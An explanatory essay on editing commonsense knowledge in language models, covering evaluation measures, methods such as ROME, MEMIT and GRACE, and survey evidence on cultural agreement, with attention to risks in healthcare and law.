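# Whose commonsense gets written into a language model: cultural differences and the risks of editing in healthcare and law

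## What it means to edit commonsense in a language model

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing a trained language model's answer on one chosen matter without retraining the model. Researchers built it mainly to correct facts that a model has wrong or that have gone out of date, such as who leads a country. More recently, some have applied it to commonsense knowledge, which is what the members of a community take to be obvious about everyday life and expect others to know. Examples are that water is wet, that people sleep at night, and that wedding guests dress up. Most of this seems too plain to argue about, but some of it varies between communities, such as what wedding guests wear or what people eat for breakfast. An edit on such a matter has to follow somebody's idea of what is obvious.

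### Language models and their weights

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how such a model is trained on a huge body of writing by guessing, checking and updating. Given the word "Mary", the model guesses the next word. The training software compares the guess with the word that really follows, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, so that "had" becomes a little more likely next time. The weights don't contain a list of facts where someone could look up Paris and correct the entry.

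A language model can continue the same opening in more than one way. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which can be followed by "right", "around" or "back". The model assigns each of these a probability and chooses among them partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time.

### Changing an answer after training

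A developer who wants a model to answer one question differently could retrain it from scratch, but this is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is cheaper. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit how the model's weights change, and *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) warns that the model may lose valuable knowledge in the process. Prompting changes no weights. The developer or a user adds the desired information to the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, and it affects the answer for as long as it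 stays there.

Knowledge editing aims to change one of a model's answers permanently without affecting the rest of its behavior. It is narrower than fine-tuning and lasts longer than a prompt. Some methods alter a small share of the model's weights. Others leave the weights alone and keep the edits in a separate store, from which software retrieves the relevant one when a question requires it. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) count both kinds as editing. They even include a method that places the edited fact and a few worked examples before the user's question, which is more or less prompting. Wang and colleagues, however, exclude document retrieval because it leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged.

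The distinction between changing a model's weights and storing edits outside it matters in practice because the outside store may work better. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a simple retrieval system beat every weight-altering method in every condition they tried. The weight edits also consistently damaged the models' other abilities, including reasoning. If the store holds its edits as text, a person can also read them and delete one, whereas a weight edit leaves only slightly different numbers to inspect.

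### How researchers judge an edit

Researchers who study model editing usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (Rome, is located in, Italy), where Rome is the subject and Italy is the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. The new object is called the edit target, and the resulting model is called the edited model.

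Wang and colleagues use one example throughout, an edit that changes the answer to "Who is the president of the USA?" from Trump to Biden. Since January 2025, a model would need the reverse edit, which illustrates why people want to edit models. The four standard measures are easiest to explain with this example.

Reliability is the share of edited questions for which the edited model gives the intended new answer. If the edit makes Biden the president, the model should name him when a user asks who the president is. Generality is whether the edit also holds for rewordings and for cases meant to follow from it, so the model should also name Biden when asked who the country's leader or head of government is.

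Locality measures whether an edit leaves alone the answers it should not affect. Updating a model's answer about the American president, for example, should not change its answer about the prime minister of the United Kingdom. Locality is judged against the model's old answer, not the correct one, so if the model had the prime minister wrong before, leaving the error in place counts as a success. A method can do very well on reliability and still fail almost completely on locality. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on a standard set of test facts, the model gave the edit target 99.9% of the time but kept only 1% of the answers that should not have changed.

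Editing a fact can also cause wrong answers to other questions about the same subject. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MEMIT, a widely used method that alters weights, by asking edited models a different question about the subject of the edit. In 70 to 75% of cases, depending on the model, the newly inserted object ranked above the right answer. This is roughly like answering "Biden" when asked where the president lives.

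Portability is whether the model can use the edited knowledge in other tasks and inferences. For example, an edit that changes who the current president is may also change the correct answer to "Which political party does the current president belong to?" Yao and colleagues introduced this measure, and on GPT-J the best method they tried got only 55% of such one-step inferences right. Ye and colleagues argue that tests of this kind make edits look weaker than they are, because the model usually has to complete a sentence fragment immediately. In an ordinary chat, recent models can combine the edited fact with other things they have learned, and even edits made with older methods then carried over to complex questions in a high share of cases. This is useful when an edit corrects a date, but it also means that a cultural slant in an edit affects more of the model's answers.

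Papers use different names for these measures. Reliability is also called efficacy or accuracy, generality generalization, and locality specificity. Benz and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that only the targeted fact should change, and "locality" to mean that an edit changes only a small part of the weights. Ye and colleagues use "generalization" mostly for what others call portability.

None of the four scores measures whether the edit target is true. Researchers sometimes deliberately insert falsehoods to test a method. For example, Benz and colleagues edited a model to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany instead of South Africa. Such an edit can score perfectly because the scores measure how well the model adopts the edit. This is tolerable for factual edits, since anyone can check them against an encyclopedia.

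### One right answer, or several

Commonsense questions often have no single correct answer to check an edit against. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023), one of the first attempts to edit commonsense in a language model, begins by contrasting two kinds of triple. The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, and every other city is a wrong answer. An apple may be red, green, yellow, white or something in between, though "transparent" is still wrong. A relation with several valid answers, such as an apple's color, is called one-to-many.

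The four measures are hard to apply to a fact like the colour of an apple. Suppose someone edits a model so that the colour of an apple is green. Reliability is perfect if the model answers "green", but the usual definitions don't specify whether the model should still accept "red". Dropping red is correct if green is meant to replace it, as Biden replaced Trump, but it is a failure of locality if the edit should have left red alone. The definitions leave this open because they were developed for facts where a new answer cancels the old one.

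Gupta and colleagues avoided this difficulty by changing the task. They gave a model whole statements to judge true or false, instead of having it complete "People eat", where rice, meat and bread are all acceptable answers. They then edited GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, to correct its wrong judgements. On one of their two test sets, the best edit corrected 88% of the errors but spoiled 7% of the judgements that had been right. Fine-tuning for a fixed number of rounds corrected 99% and spoiled 55%, while stopping early spoiled about 10% but corrected only half the errors. So commonsense judgements can be edited, at least when they are true-or-false judgements and the model is this small.

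With true-or-false labels, the statements that apples are red and that apples are green can both be true, but someone still has to choose one label for each statement. The test data labels "Furnishings make noise" as false, and the accompanying reasoning, which the researchers generated with the language model GPT-3, includes the claim that inanimate objects cannot make noise. Some people might point to creaking beds or alarm clocks as counterexamples. If the labels are open to dispute even for furniture, it's hard to expect them to be reliable for what a family owes an ageing parent or what counts as a polite refusal.

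### The warning about healthcare and law

*ConKE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses one model to flag implausible commonsense in another and then edits it. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues call commonsense knowledge "inherently culturally and contextually variable" and write that the knowledge inserted into a model must not favour certain views over others, especially in sensitive uses such as healthcare and law. To prevent this, they say they have human experts cross-check for bias, and they propose regular audits to keep the system's performance fair.

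Gupta and colleagues had made a similar point two years earlier. They say that commonsense varies significantly across locations and cultures, and that biases and stereotypes in the data used for editing may lead to harmful judgements. They don't mention healthcare or law. To address the problem, they recommend that future work use meticulously curated datasets.

Zhang and colleagues do not lay their warning out as an argument, but it has the shape of one:

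1. Commonsense varies by culture and context.
2. An edit writes one view into the model.
3. In healthcare and law, favouring one view can do harm.
4. Expert review and regular audits reduce that harm.

Expert review here means qualified people judging the content of an edit or the output of the edited model. An audit is a planned, repeatable test of the edited model against stated criteria, with results reported separately for each group.

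Both warnings are a few sentences long. Neither is based on an experiment with people from different cultures or on a case from a clinic or a court. They are reasons to investigate, not findings, and each premise needs its own test.

Commonsense clearly varies between communities, and the danger of editing it depends on how much. If communities disagreed about breakfast and little else, the danger would be small and easy to contain. Whether an edit favours one view depends on what happens to the other answers. An edit that teaches a model that apples can be green favours nobody if the model still accepts that they can be red. Even a one-sided edit causes harm in healthcare or law only if it affects an answer that a patient, doctor, client or judge acts on.

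The premise about experts and audits may be the shakiest. Zhang and colleagues say they use expert checks, but they only propose audits. Their expert annotators were graduate students with experience in language processing and commonsense research, which is a reasonable background for judging whether a sentence is plausible but doesn't particularly qualify them to spot a slant in medical or legal advice. The ethics statement is also in some tension with the limitations section, where they ask for human checks so that edits fit "broader consensus and expert judgment". A consensus is usually the majority's view, so an edit could follow it, pass every reviewer, and still remove the minority answer they meant to protect in the ethics statement.

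## How far people agree on commonsense, within and across cultures

Whether commonsense varies between communities depends on what people mean by the word. Sometimes they mean correct beliefs about everyday matters, such as the belief that ice melts in the sun, which is correct in every community. At other times they mean the beliefs a community takes for granted, which might vary a lot and can also be false.

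Most tests of commonsense in AI treat it as correct belief and count how often a model chooses the answer a researcher has marked as right. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) object that other people may disagree with the researcher's answer. They cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the original labels.

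Common sense is usually defined as what all sensible people know. *How "Common" is Common Sense?*, a project page from CSSLab, a social science lab at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that this definition is circular, because the only way to tell that people are sensible is that they have common sense. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a large number of people what they believe and counting how many agree, without deciding who is sensible.

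### How Whiting and Watts measured agreement

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts collected 4,407 short statements for *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). Somebody had treated each statement as obvious, or at least as plausible enough to persuade others. The statements came from news articles, American campaign emails, books of aphorisms and two databases built to give AI systems commonsense. Members of the public wrote the rest. They range from "A ball is round" to "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love".

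In September 2022, Whiting and Watts recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the answers of 2,046 of them. Each person read 50 randomly chosen statements, and each statement received about 23 ratings. For each statement, participants were asked whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

The second question is included because people use commonsense to deal with each other. Penn Today, the university's news site, gives the example of drivers staying off the sidewalk and pedestrians not walking into moving cars. This works only if each group expects the other to know the rules.

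The first question gives a number called consensus. If p is the share of people who agree with a statement, then

consensus = 2 × |p − 0.5|

Consensus is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all agree. It is also 1 when they all disagree, since a statement that everyone rejects is as settled as one that everyone accepts. The second question gives awareness, which is the share of people who correctly predicted which side the majority would take. The final score, which Whiting and Watts call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

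commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

A geometric mean is low if either number is low, so a statement scores well only if people agree about it and know that they agree.

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, 22 people rated the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country". Nineteen agreed, so p is about 0.86 and consensus is about 0.73. Twenty-one of the 22 correctly predicted that most people would agree, so awareness is about 0.95. The statement's score is the square root of 0.73 × 0.95, which is about 0.83, or 83%.

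A statement scores this high only if a large majority gives the same answer. Twelve of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", a consensus of only 0.14. Even if all 21 had correctly predicted the majority's answer, the statement could not have scored above 38%.

With so few raters, the score of any single statement is rough. If two of the nineteen people who valued experience had changed their minds, the 83% would have dropped to 72%. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by splitting the 2,046 people into random halves and scoring every statement twice. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. They take the mismatch as a sign of how much people differ, but each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, so some of it must be due to chance.

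### What people agreed on

People agreed most on plain, factual statements about the physical world, according to CSSLab's own summary of the 2024 paper. Statements that raters classed as facts, such as that the Pope leads the Catholic Church, scored 9.4 points higher on average than those they classed as opinions. Literal statements also scored higher than figures of speech, and descriptions of physical reality scored higher than descriptions of social life.

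Scores also varied by subject. *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu's (2024) slide summary of the paper, lists technology, natural science and geography among the high-scoring subjects, and philosophy, social science and religion among the low-scoring ones. On average, people estimated almost perfectly how many others agreed with them on technical topics, but they consistently overestimated agreement on religion. This is a problem for anyone who writes a knowledge edit, because religious beliefs are among the most likely to divide people, yet their holders tend to think they are more widely shared than they are.

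Whiting and Watts also measured how much whole groups have in common, by searching for the largest set of people who gave identical answers on a given share of the statements. Liu reports that in a sample of 50 statements, only about 8% of people matched on a quarter of them, and almost nobody matched on half. The test was strict, since two people matched on a statement only if they gave the same answers to both questions. Nobody had rated every statement, so a statistical model filled in most of the answers, which Whiting and Watts think made agreement look higher than it is.

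The choice of statements has the opposite effect and tends to understate agreement. Nearly two thirds of the 4,407 were opinions, and several hundred were lines from campaign emails that few people would call commonsense, such as a complaint that Democrats have held up real change. People often don't bother to write down beliefs that everyone shares, so a collection of things people have said probably underrepresents those beliefs.

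### Individual differences or cultural ones

Whiting and Watts found that age, education and political leaning made no significant difference to how high people scored, although the researchers had expected demographic groups to differ. Scores did vary significantly with social perceptiveness, the ability to tell what others are thinking or feeling. Whiting told Penn Today that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own".

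This suggests the objection that commonsense may vary by person rather than by culture. If so, there would be no Kenyan or Iranian answer for an edit to displace, only a majority answer and many scattered dissenters.

Whiting and Watts's survey can't show how far people agree on commonsense across cultures, because nearly everyone in it lived in one country. Of the 2,141 people they first recruited, all but ten were in the United States. About 80% of the final sample was white, and every statement was in English. Whiting and Watts don't claim otherwise, and they name a global version of the survey as the logical next step.

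Even among Americans, similar scores across demographic groups do not show that the groups hold the same beliefs. A person's score depends on how often they agree with the majority and how well they predict the majority's opinion. If Democrats rejected one popular belief and Republicans another, the two groups could still have the same average score.

If people within a culture disagreed about commonsense, an edit that favoured one person's idea of what is obvious would still leave others out. Such disagreement would need a different remedy, though, because storing a separate answer for each country helps only when countries differ.

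### The same questions for language models

Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the two questions about all 4,407 statements and treated each model as another survey respondent. A model's consensus score was how often its own answer matched the human majority, and its awareness score was how often it predicted that majority correctly. The models averaged 72% on the combined score. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, reached 82% and scored higher than about 65% of the people. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person.

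They also treated each model as a whole population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 70%, they assumed that 70 out of 100 imaginary people agreed with the statement. They could then calculate consensus and awareness as before. For the statement about experience and running a country, GPT-3.5 produced a population in which 95% agreed but only 40% expected others to agree. That gave the statement a score of 60%, compared with 83% among real people. Across all statements, the best models' scores correlated at 0.43 with the human scores, well below the 0.60 correlation between two random halves of the human sample.

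Many of the models gave almost every statement a probability close to 0 or 100%, including statements that people disagreed about. Nguyen and colleagues think the likely cause is the later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for giving preferred answers. If they are right, a model may have lost much of the disagreement in its training text before anyone edits the model.

*PNAS Nexus* published this work in 2026, but most of the models in it, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2, were old by then. Developers have since replaced them several times, so the rankings are mostly of historical interest. Researchers can still reuse the method on any model and any population, including one outside the United States.

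Both parts of a model's score reward siding with the majority or predicting it, so a developer who edited a model to raise its score would be teaching it majority opinion. That would be reasonable for a statement that 95% of people support, but strange for the claim that success is mostly showing up, which 57% believe.

### Testing models on local knowledge

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes general commonsense, such as the fact that lemons are sour, from cultural commonsense, which is obvious to people inside a culture but may not be to people outside it. One of its examples is that wedding dresses are typically red in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France.

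One test had language models fill a gap in a sentence, such as which side the driver's seat is on in China, by choosing from about four options. It had 125 items for each of five countries. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 81% right for the United States, 85% for China and 81% for India, but only 53% for Kenya and 44% for Iran. Asking in the local language didn't reliably help. GPT-4's score rose to 51% for Iran in Farsi but fell to 45% for Kenya in Swahili.

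These numbers are now out of date, but one detail of the scoring still matters. Some questions had several right answers, such as inches and feet for American units of length, and Shen and colleagues counted a model as correct if it gave any one of them. An edited model that could no longer produce "feet" and only ever answered "inches" would still be scored as fully correct.

*Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger and newer test, an international version of PIQA, which tests practical knowledge about physical objects in English. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote or translated its questions. The May 2026 version covers 141 language varieties and has two parts. For the first part, speakers of 136 varieties wrote their own questions about things that an average native speaker would probably know. Each question has one right and one wrong answer.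 One group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to make sure they sounded realistic. The second part has the same 103 questions, translated from English, in 131 varieties, with four possible answers each.

The organisers counted about 60% of the locally written questions as "culturally specific". A question earned the label if it met at least one of three criteria:

- it uses words that don't translate well into English, such as the names of local dishes or brands
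- it describes particular holidays, folklore, traditions or sayings
- its right answer probably varies by region, for example because of local laws or customs

Only the last criterion is about answers that differ between cultures, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that 60% of commonsense differs. A question about how to cook a local dish can meet the first criterion even though nobody would dispute the answer, because people elsewhere might never have heard of the dish. The organisers also asked for culturally specific questions and gave them priority when they chose the final 100 for each language. All of the questions in Italian, Hindi and Yoruba have the label, compared with 13% of those in English and 3% of those in Canadian French. This gap mostly reflects what the contributors chose to write about, but it may also reflect that a native English speaker assigned most of the labels, working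 from English translations.

The translated part contains some evidence of agreement across languages. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions about things like the properties of objects, spatial reasoning and basic counting, and tried to avoid local customs. Native speakers of each language then checked that the right answer was still right after translation. Only six questions were dropped, all because of ambiguous wording. In at least 25 of the languages, for instance, the same verb means "melt" and "dissolve", which made a question about sugar ambiguous. Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria, lost two more questions because it has no words for north, south, east and west. For the remaining 103, the contributors settled on the same right answers in every language. This shows that a common core of commonsense exists across many languages, but not how large it is, because the writers chose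 questions they expected to work across cultures.

Chang and colleagues found that models do much better in some languages than in others. The best model they tested with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma 4 31B, got an average of 88% of the translated questions right in European languages and about 61% in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Some closed models averaged over 90% across all languages, but even the best of them had a gap of 68 percentage points between its strongest and weakest languages. In Ekpeye, no model they tested got much more than a third of the questions right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

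These gaps are about what models know, and a model can fail in Ekpeye simply because it can't read Ekpeye. Lingala and Malagasy give better evidence of missing local knowledge. In Lingala the best result was 92% on the translated questions but 72% on the local ones, and in Malagasy it fell from 95% to 76%, even though the local questions are easier to guess, with two options instead of four. So the models could handle both languages but didn't know enough about their speakers' lives, although local questions vary in difficulty and there are only 100 per language.

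Neither test measures how much people within a country disagree. Each local question in *Global PIQA* has one answer that its writers consider clearly right. Chang and colleagues warn that the questions reflect particular contributors and may not represent whole cultures.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) describes a survey that compared how 25,422 people in 90 societies judge everyday behaviour. The researchers combined 15 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, kissing, arguing and eating, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a job interview, to get 150 cases, like eating in a library or singing on a bus. Each person rated some of them on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

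The researchers found that people in different societies mostly agreed, with norms "varying far more across situations than across societies". Whether someone may sing, for example, depends much more on whether they are at a party or a funeral than on which country they are in. People also agreed on what was wrong with each act. The researchers split the societies into two halves by how much weight they give to the care and freedom of individuals, compared with loyalty, authority and purity. Both halves picked out nearly the same acts as vulgar (a correlation of 0.96) and nearly the same acts as inconsiderate (0.92).

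Societies that put more weight on care and freedom are more permissive overall, and this measure accounts for 57% of the variation in how permissive societies are. Ethiopia scored lowest on it and Sweden highest, and the researchers estimate that a difference of that size goes with an average shift of about 0.9 points on the six-point scale. The more individualistic societies are also relatively relaxed about vulgar behaviour but relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour, so a single "strict" or "permissive" setting for each country would get some answers wrong.

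Norms also change, though slowly. The researchers compared their results with a similar survey from 2000 to 2003. In the 22 societies of their main comparison, ratings of crying became more favourable everywhere, while ratings of arguing and flirting became less favourable in most places. An edit about manners can therefore go out of date, as an edit about who is president can, but no single event marks when it does.

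This is the best evidence against exaggerating cultural differences, but it has limits. Local researchers recruited whoever they could. The participants' average age was 27, and at least 55% were students, who may resemble each other across countries more than older people do. Ethics committees also had some questions removed in places where the answers might have differed from those elsewhere. The surveys in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait left out kissing, and the one in Kuwait also left out flirting.

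The larger problem is that all 150 cases are about small things people do in public. Nobody rated whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth or what a reasonable person would do when provoked. People may agree about singing on buses and still disagree about those questions, which are closer to what matters in a hospital or a court.

Research on how people think, rather than what they believe, gives another reason for caution. In *The Geography of Thought*, the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that Westerners tend to focus on separate objects and East Asians on the whole scene. Lacko, Cenek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across 11 Countries*. They gave 993 participants from countries including Germany, Ghana, Brazil and Taiwan simple visual tasks, such as finding one shape inside a pattern or recognising a large figure made of small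 ones.

*Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking* (University of the Philippines, 2026) reports no clear divide between East and West. Filipino and Slovak participants had similar results. Taiwan was the only East Asian country of the eleven, so the study is a fairly weak test of a theory about East Asia, and it provides no direct evidence about commonsense beliefs. But it is a good reason not to assume that giving a model one "Eastern" answer and one "Western" answer covers the world. Shen and colleagues, for instance, describe a difference that puts Romania and Japan on one side and the United States and Finland on the other.

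### Three kinds of difference

Cultures do differ, but whether a model should keep each culture's answer depends on what they differ about.

Some differences are about local facts. In China the driver sits on the left side of the car, and in Japan on the right. A person in either country can accept both facts, and they seem to conflict only when someone asks where the driver sits without naming the country.

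In other cases people have different norms for the same act. Shen and colleagues report that people in Romania, Japan and Russia expect visitors to bring a gift, while people in the United States and Finland don't. A model that advises guests needs to account for both norms.

Sometimes, though, people hold conflicting beliefs about the same fact. *Common sense*, an article about folk wisdom for researchers who study traditional medicine, reports that for Aboriginal Australians it was commonsense to "sleep away the poison" after a snakebite and to rest for several days with the bitten limb under sand or earth. People who believe sleep gets rid of venom and people who believe it doesn't can't both be right, wherever they live.

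A simple way to tell these cases apart is to add the name of the place or group to each answer. "In China the driver sits on the left" and "in Japan the driver sits on the right" are both true, as are "Romanian hosts expect a gift" and "Finnish hosts don't". But adding "in Australia" to a claim about venom doesn't change whether it is true, because venom works the same way whatever people believe about it. The only version that becomes true is "some people believe that sleep removes the venom", which is a claim about people's beliefs, not about venom. A model should know that people believe this, especially if it talks to nurses, but it should not give the belief as advice to someone with a snakebite.

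Only local facts and norms justify keeping several answers, because deleting one would make the model wrong about some place or some people. When people hold conflicting beliefs about the same fact, deleting the false one makes the model more accurate. If the evidence doesn't yet show which belief is false, the model should give both and say that the question is open, until the evidence settles it.

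A relativist, who holds that truth itself depends on the community, would reject this. On that view, calling the belief about venom false just imposes one community's standards on another. Whiting and Watts's survey method has no answer key and uses people's agreement to decide what counts as commonsense. This doesn't support relativism, because the method measures only agreement, and a statement could score 100% in some community and still be false. *Common sense, scientific images, and the aesthetic mode of knowing* describes how physics came to contradict intuitions about time and space that almost everyone shared. The physicists were right even while other people still held those intuitions. The philosopher Theodore Sider makes the general point in a passage that *Mereological Anti-Conservatism* quotes, asking why "the inherited prejudices of our forebears" should count for anything.

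Relativism would also protect minorities poorly, though the wish to protect them is often what draws people to it. If agreement within a community made a belief true, anyone who disagreed with their own community would be wrong by definition, and an edit that wrote the majority's view into a model could never be a mistake.

Still, people with power have often dismissed other people's knowledge as superstition without checking it, and a developer could easily do the same. The remedy is to look at the evidence, including evidence from the people who hold the belief. A developer can do this without accepting that venom works differently in different cultures.

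Norms are harder to handle because some of them hurt people. A model can accurately describe a cruel norm without endorsing it. Advising a visitor to Bucharest to bring flowers does no harm, but survey evidence that most people in a place approve of a norm doesn't make it right to follow. The case for keeping several answers is therefore stronger when the model describes what people do and expect than when it tells someone what to do.

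Real beliefs often mix these kinds. *Common sense* mentions that women in China traditionally don't wash their hair for a month after giving birth and avoid certain foods. This is true as a description of what a new mother's family may expect of her. If the family also believes that washing her hair would make her ill, that is a health claim, which is true or false for mothers everywhere. If an editor deletes both the custom and the health claim as false, the model loses its knowledge of the custom, but if the editor protects both as culture, the model may give bad medical advice.

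## How an edit changes a model's answer

Deleting a false health claim while keeping the custom that goes with it requires precise editing. Methods that change a model's weights usually start by looking for the part of the model that produces an answer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. These hidden states pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a part called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

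### Finding where an answer comes from

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a search method called causal tracing. They run the model on the same text under three conditions. One text is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the text normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
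2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state carried information that the answer depends on.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" adds noise to the subject's name in a prompt, then restores the model's original hidden states one at a time, for every token and layer. Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.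 The paper concludes that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once the model has finished reading its name.

The place tracing identifies isn't always the best place to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes surprising differences between the two, and Gupta and colleagues cite it as showing that edits at many early layers also work well. Tracing shows that an answer depends on a hidden state, but not that the model stores the fact there.

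### Rewriting a layer

Meng and colleagues change a model's answer by editing one weight matrix in the MLP, which they treat as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that represents the subject, such as Michael Jordan. Multiplying the key by the matrix gives the value, another list of numbers that makes the model more likely to mention things it has learned about him, such as basketball. An edit changes the matrix so that the same key gives a different value. Their first method, ROME, edits one fact in one layer.

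Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT. The software first searches for a hidden state that would make the model produce the edit target, trying it with several random openings before the sentence so that it doesn't work in only one context. No weights change at this stage. MEMIT then calculates a change to the weights that makes the layers produce roughly that hidden state by themselves. For a single layer, the change is

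Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where

- W₀ is the layer's original weight matrix, and Δ is what MEMIT adds to it, so the new weights are W₀ + Δ
- K₁ contains the keys of the edited subjects, one in each column
- M₁ contains the new values for those keys, and R = M₁ − W₀K₁ is the gap between the new values and what the old weights produce
- C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over the keys k from a large sample of ordinary text, and it stands in for everything the layer already stores, which nobody can list
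- λ is a number that sets how strongly to protect the old contents
- ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ means taking its inverse

The formula gives the weights with the smallest total squared error across the old and new pairs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference from ROME, which forces the new pair to fit exactly.

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but an example with two is enough to show how it works. Suppose a layer has the key (1, 0) for apples and (0, 1) for limes. The first number of its output pushes the model towards "red" and the second towards "green". With a semicolon between the rows, the original weights are

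W₀ = [1 0; 0 1]

so apples give (1, 0), which is red, and limes give (0, 1), which is green. Someone now wants the model to say that apples are green. The new value for apples is (0, 1), so R = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). If both keys are equally common in ordinary text, the average of kkᵀ is [0.5 0; 0 0.5], and choosing λ = 0.5 gives C₀ = [0.25 0; 0 0.25]. Then

C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ = [1.25 0; 0 0.25], with the inverse [0.8 0; 0 4]

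R K₁ᵀ = [−1 0; 1 0]

Δ = [−0.8 0; 0.8 0]

W₀ + Δ = [0.2 0; 0.8 1]

Apples now give (0.2, 0.8), so "green" has the higher score, and limes still give (0, 1). With λ = 2, apples would have given (0.5, 0.5), a tie, because that setting puts more weight on keeping the old answer.

The same change can affect subjects that nobody meant to edit. Suppose cherries have the key (1, 0.5), which partly resembles the key for apples. Before the edit, this key produced the output (1, 0.5), which stands for red. Afterwards it produces (0.2, 1.3), so the model now answers that cherries are green as well.

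MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once. The model then gave the edit target 96.7% of the time and got 89.7% of rewordings right, while its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. With ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, the model gave the edit target 21% of the time. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J take about nine hours. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT edits made one at a time, rather than all at once, increasingly changed the model's answers about other subjects.

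MEMIT also doesn't allow a list of edits to contain two different objects for the same subject and relation. If a list has Michael Jordan playing baseball, it can't also have him playing soccer. This rule prevents contradictions about who is president, but it also restricts commonsense edits, since nobody can use one list to tell the model both that apples are red and that they are green.

### Leaving the weights alone

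*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) presents GRACE, a method that stores corrections next to the model. Each correction has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the model's hidden state at a chosen layer when it made the mistake. The value is a replacement hidden state, which GRACE trains until it leads to the right answer. For each new question, GRACE measures the distance between the question's hidden state at that layer and the nearest key. If the distance is within that key's radius, GRACE swaps in the stored value. Otherwise, the layer works as before.

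The radius determines how far a correction reaches. When a new correction is close to an old one with the same answer, GRACE widens the old radius to cover both. If the answers differ, it shrinks both radii to half the distance between the keys. So GRACE can store different answers to similar questions if the model represents the questions differently enough.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 corrections to T5, a small question-answering model. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both wrong and missed answers. The edited model scored 0.96 on the corrected questions, and its score on its original test questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. With ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 0.82 on the corrected questions and 0.56 on the original ones. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged, but other answers can still change. In a second task,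 a model sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic, and after 381 GRACE edits its accuracy on older documents fell from 99% to 81%. Presumably some of those documents were within the radius of a correction meant for newer ones.

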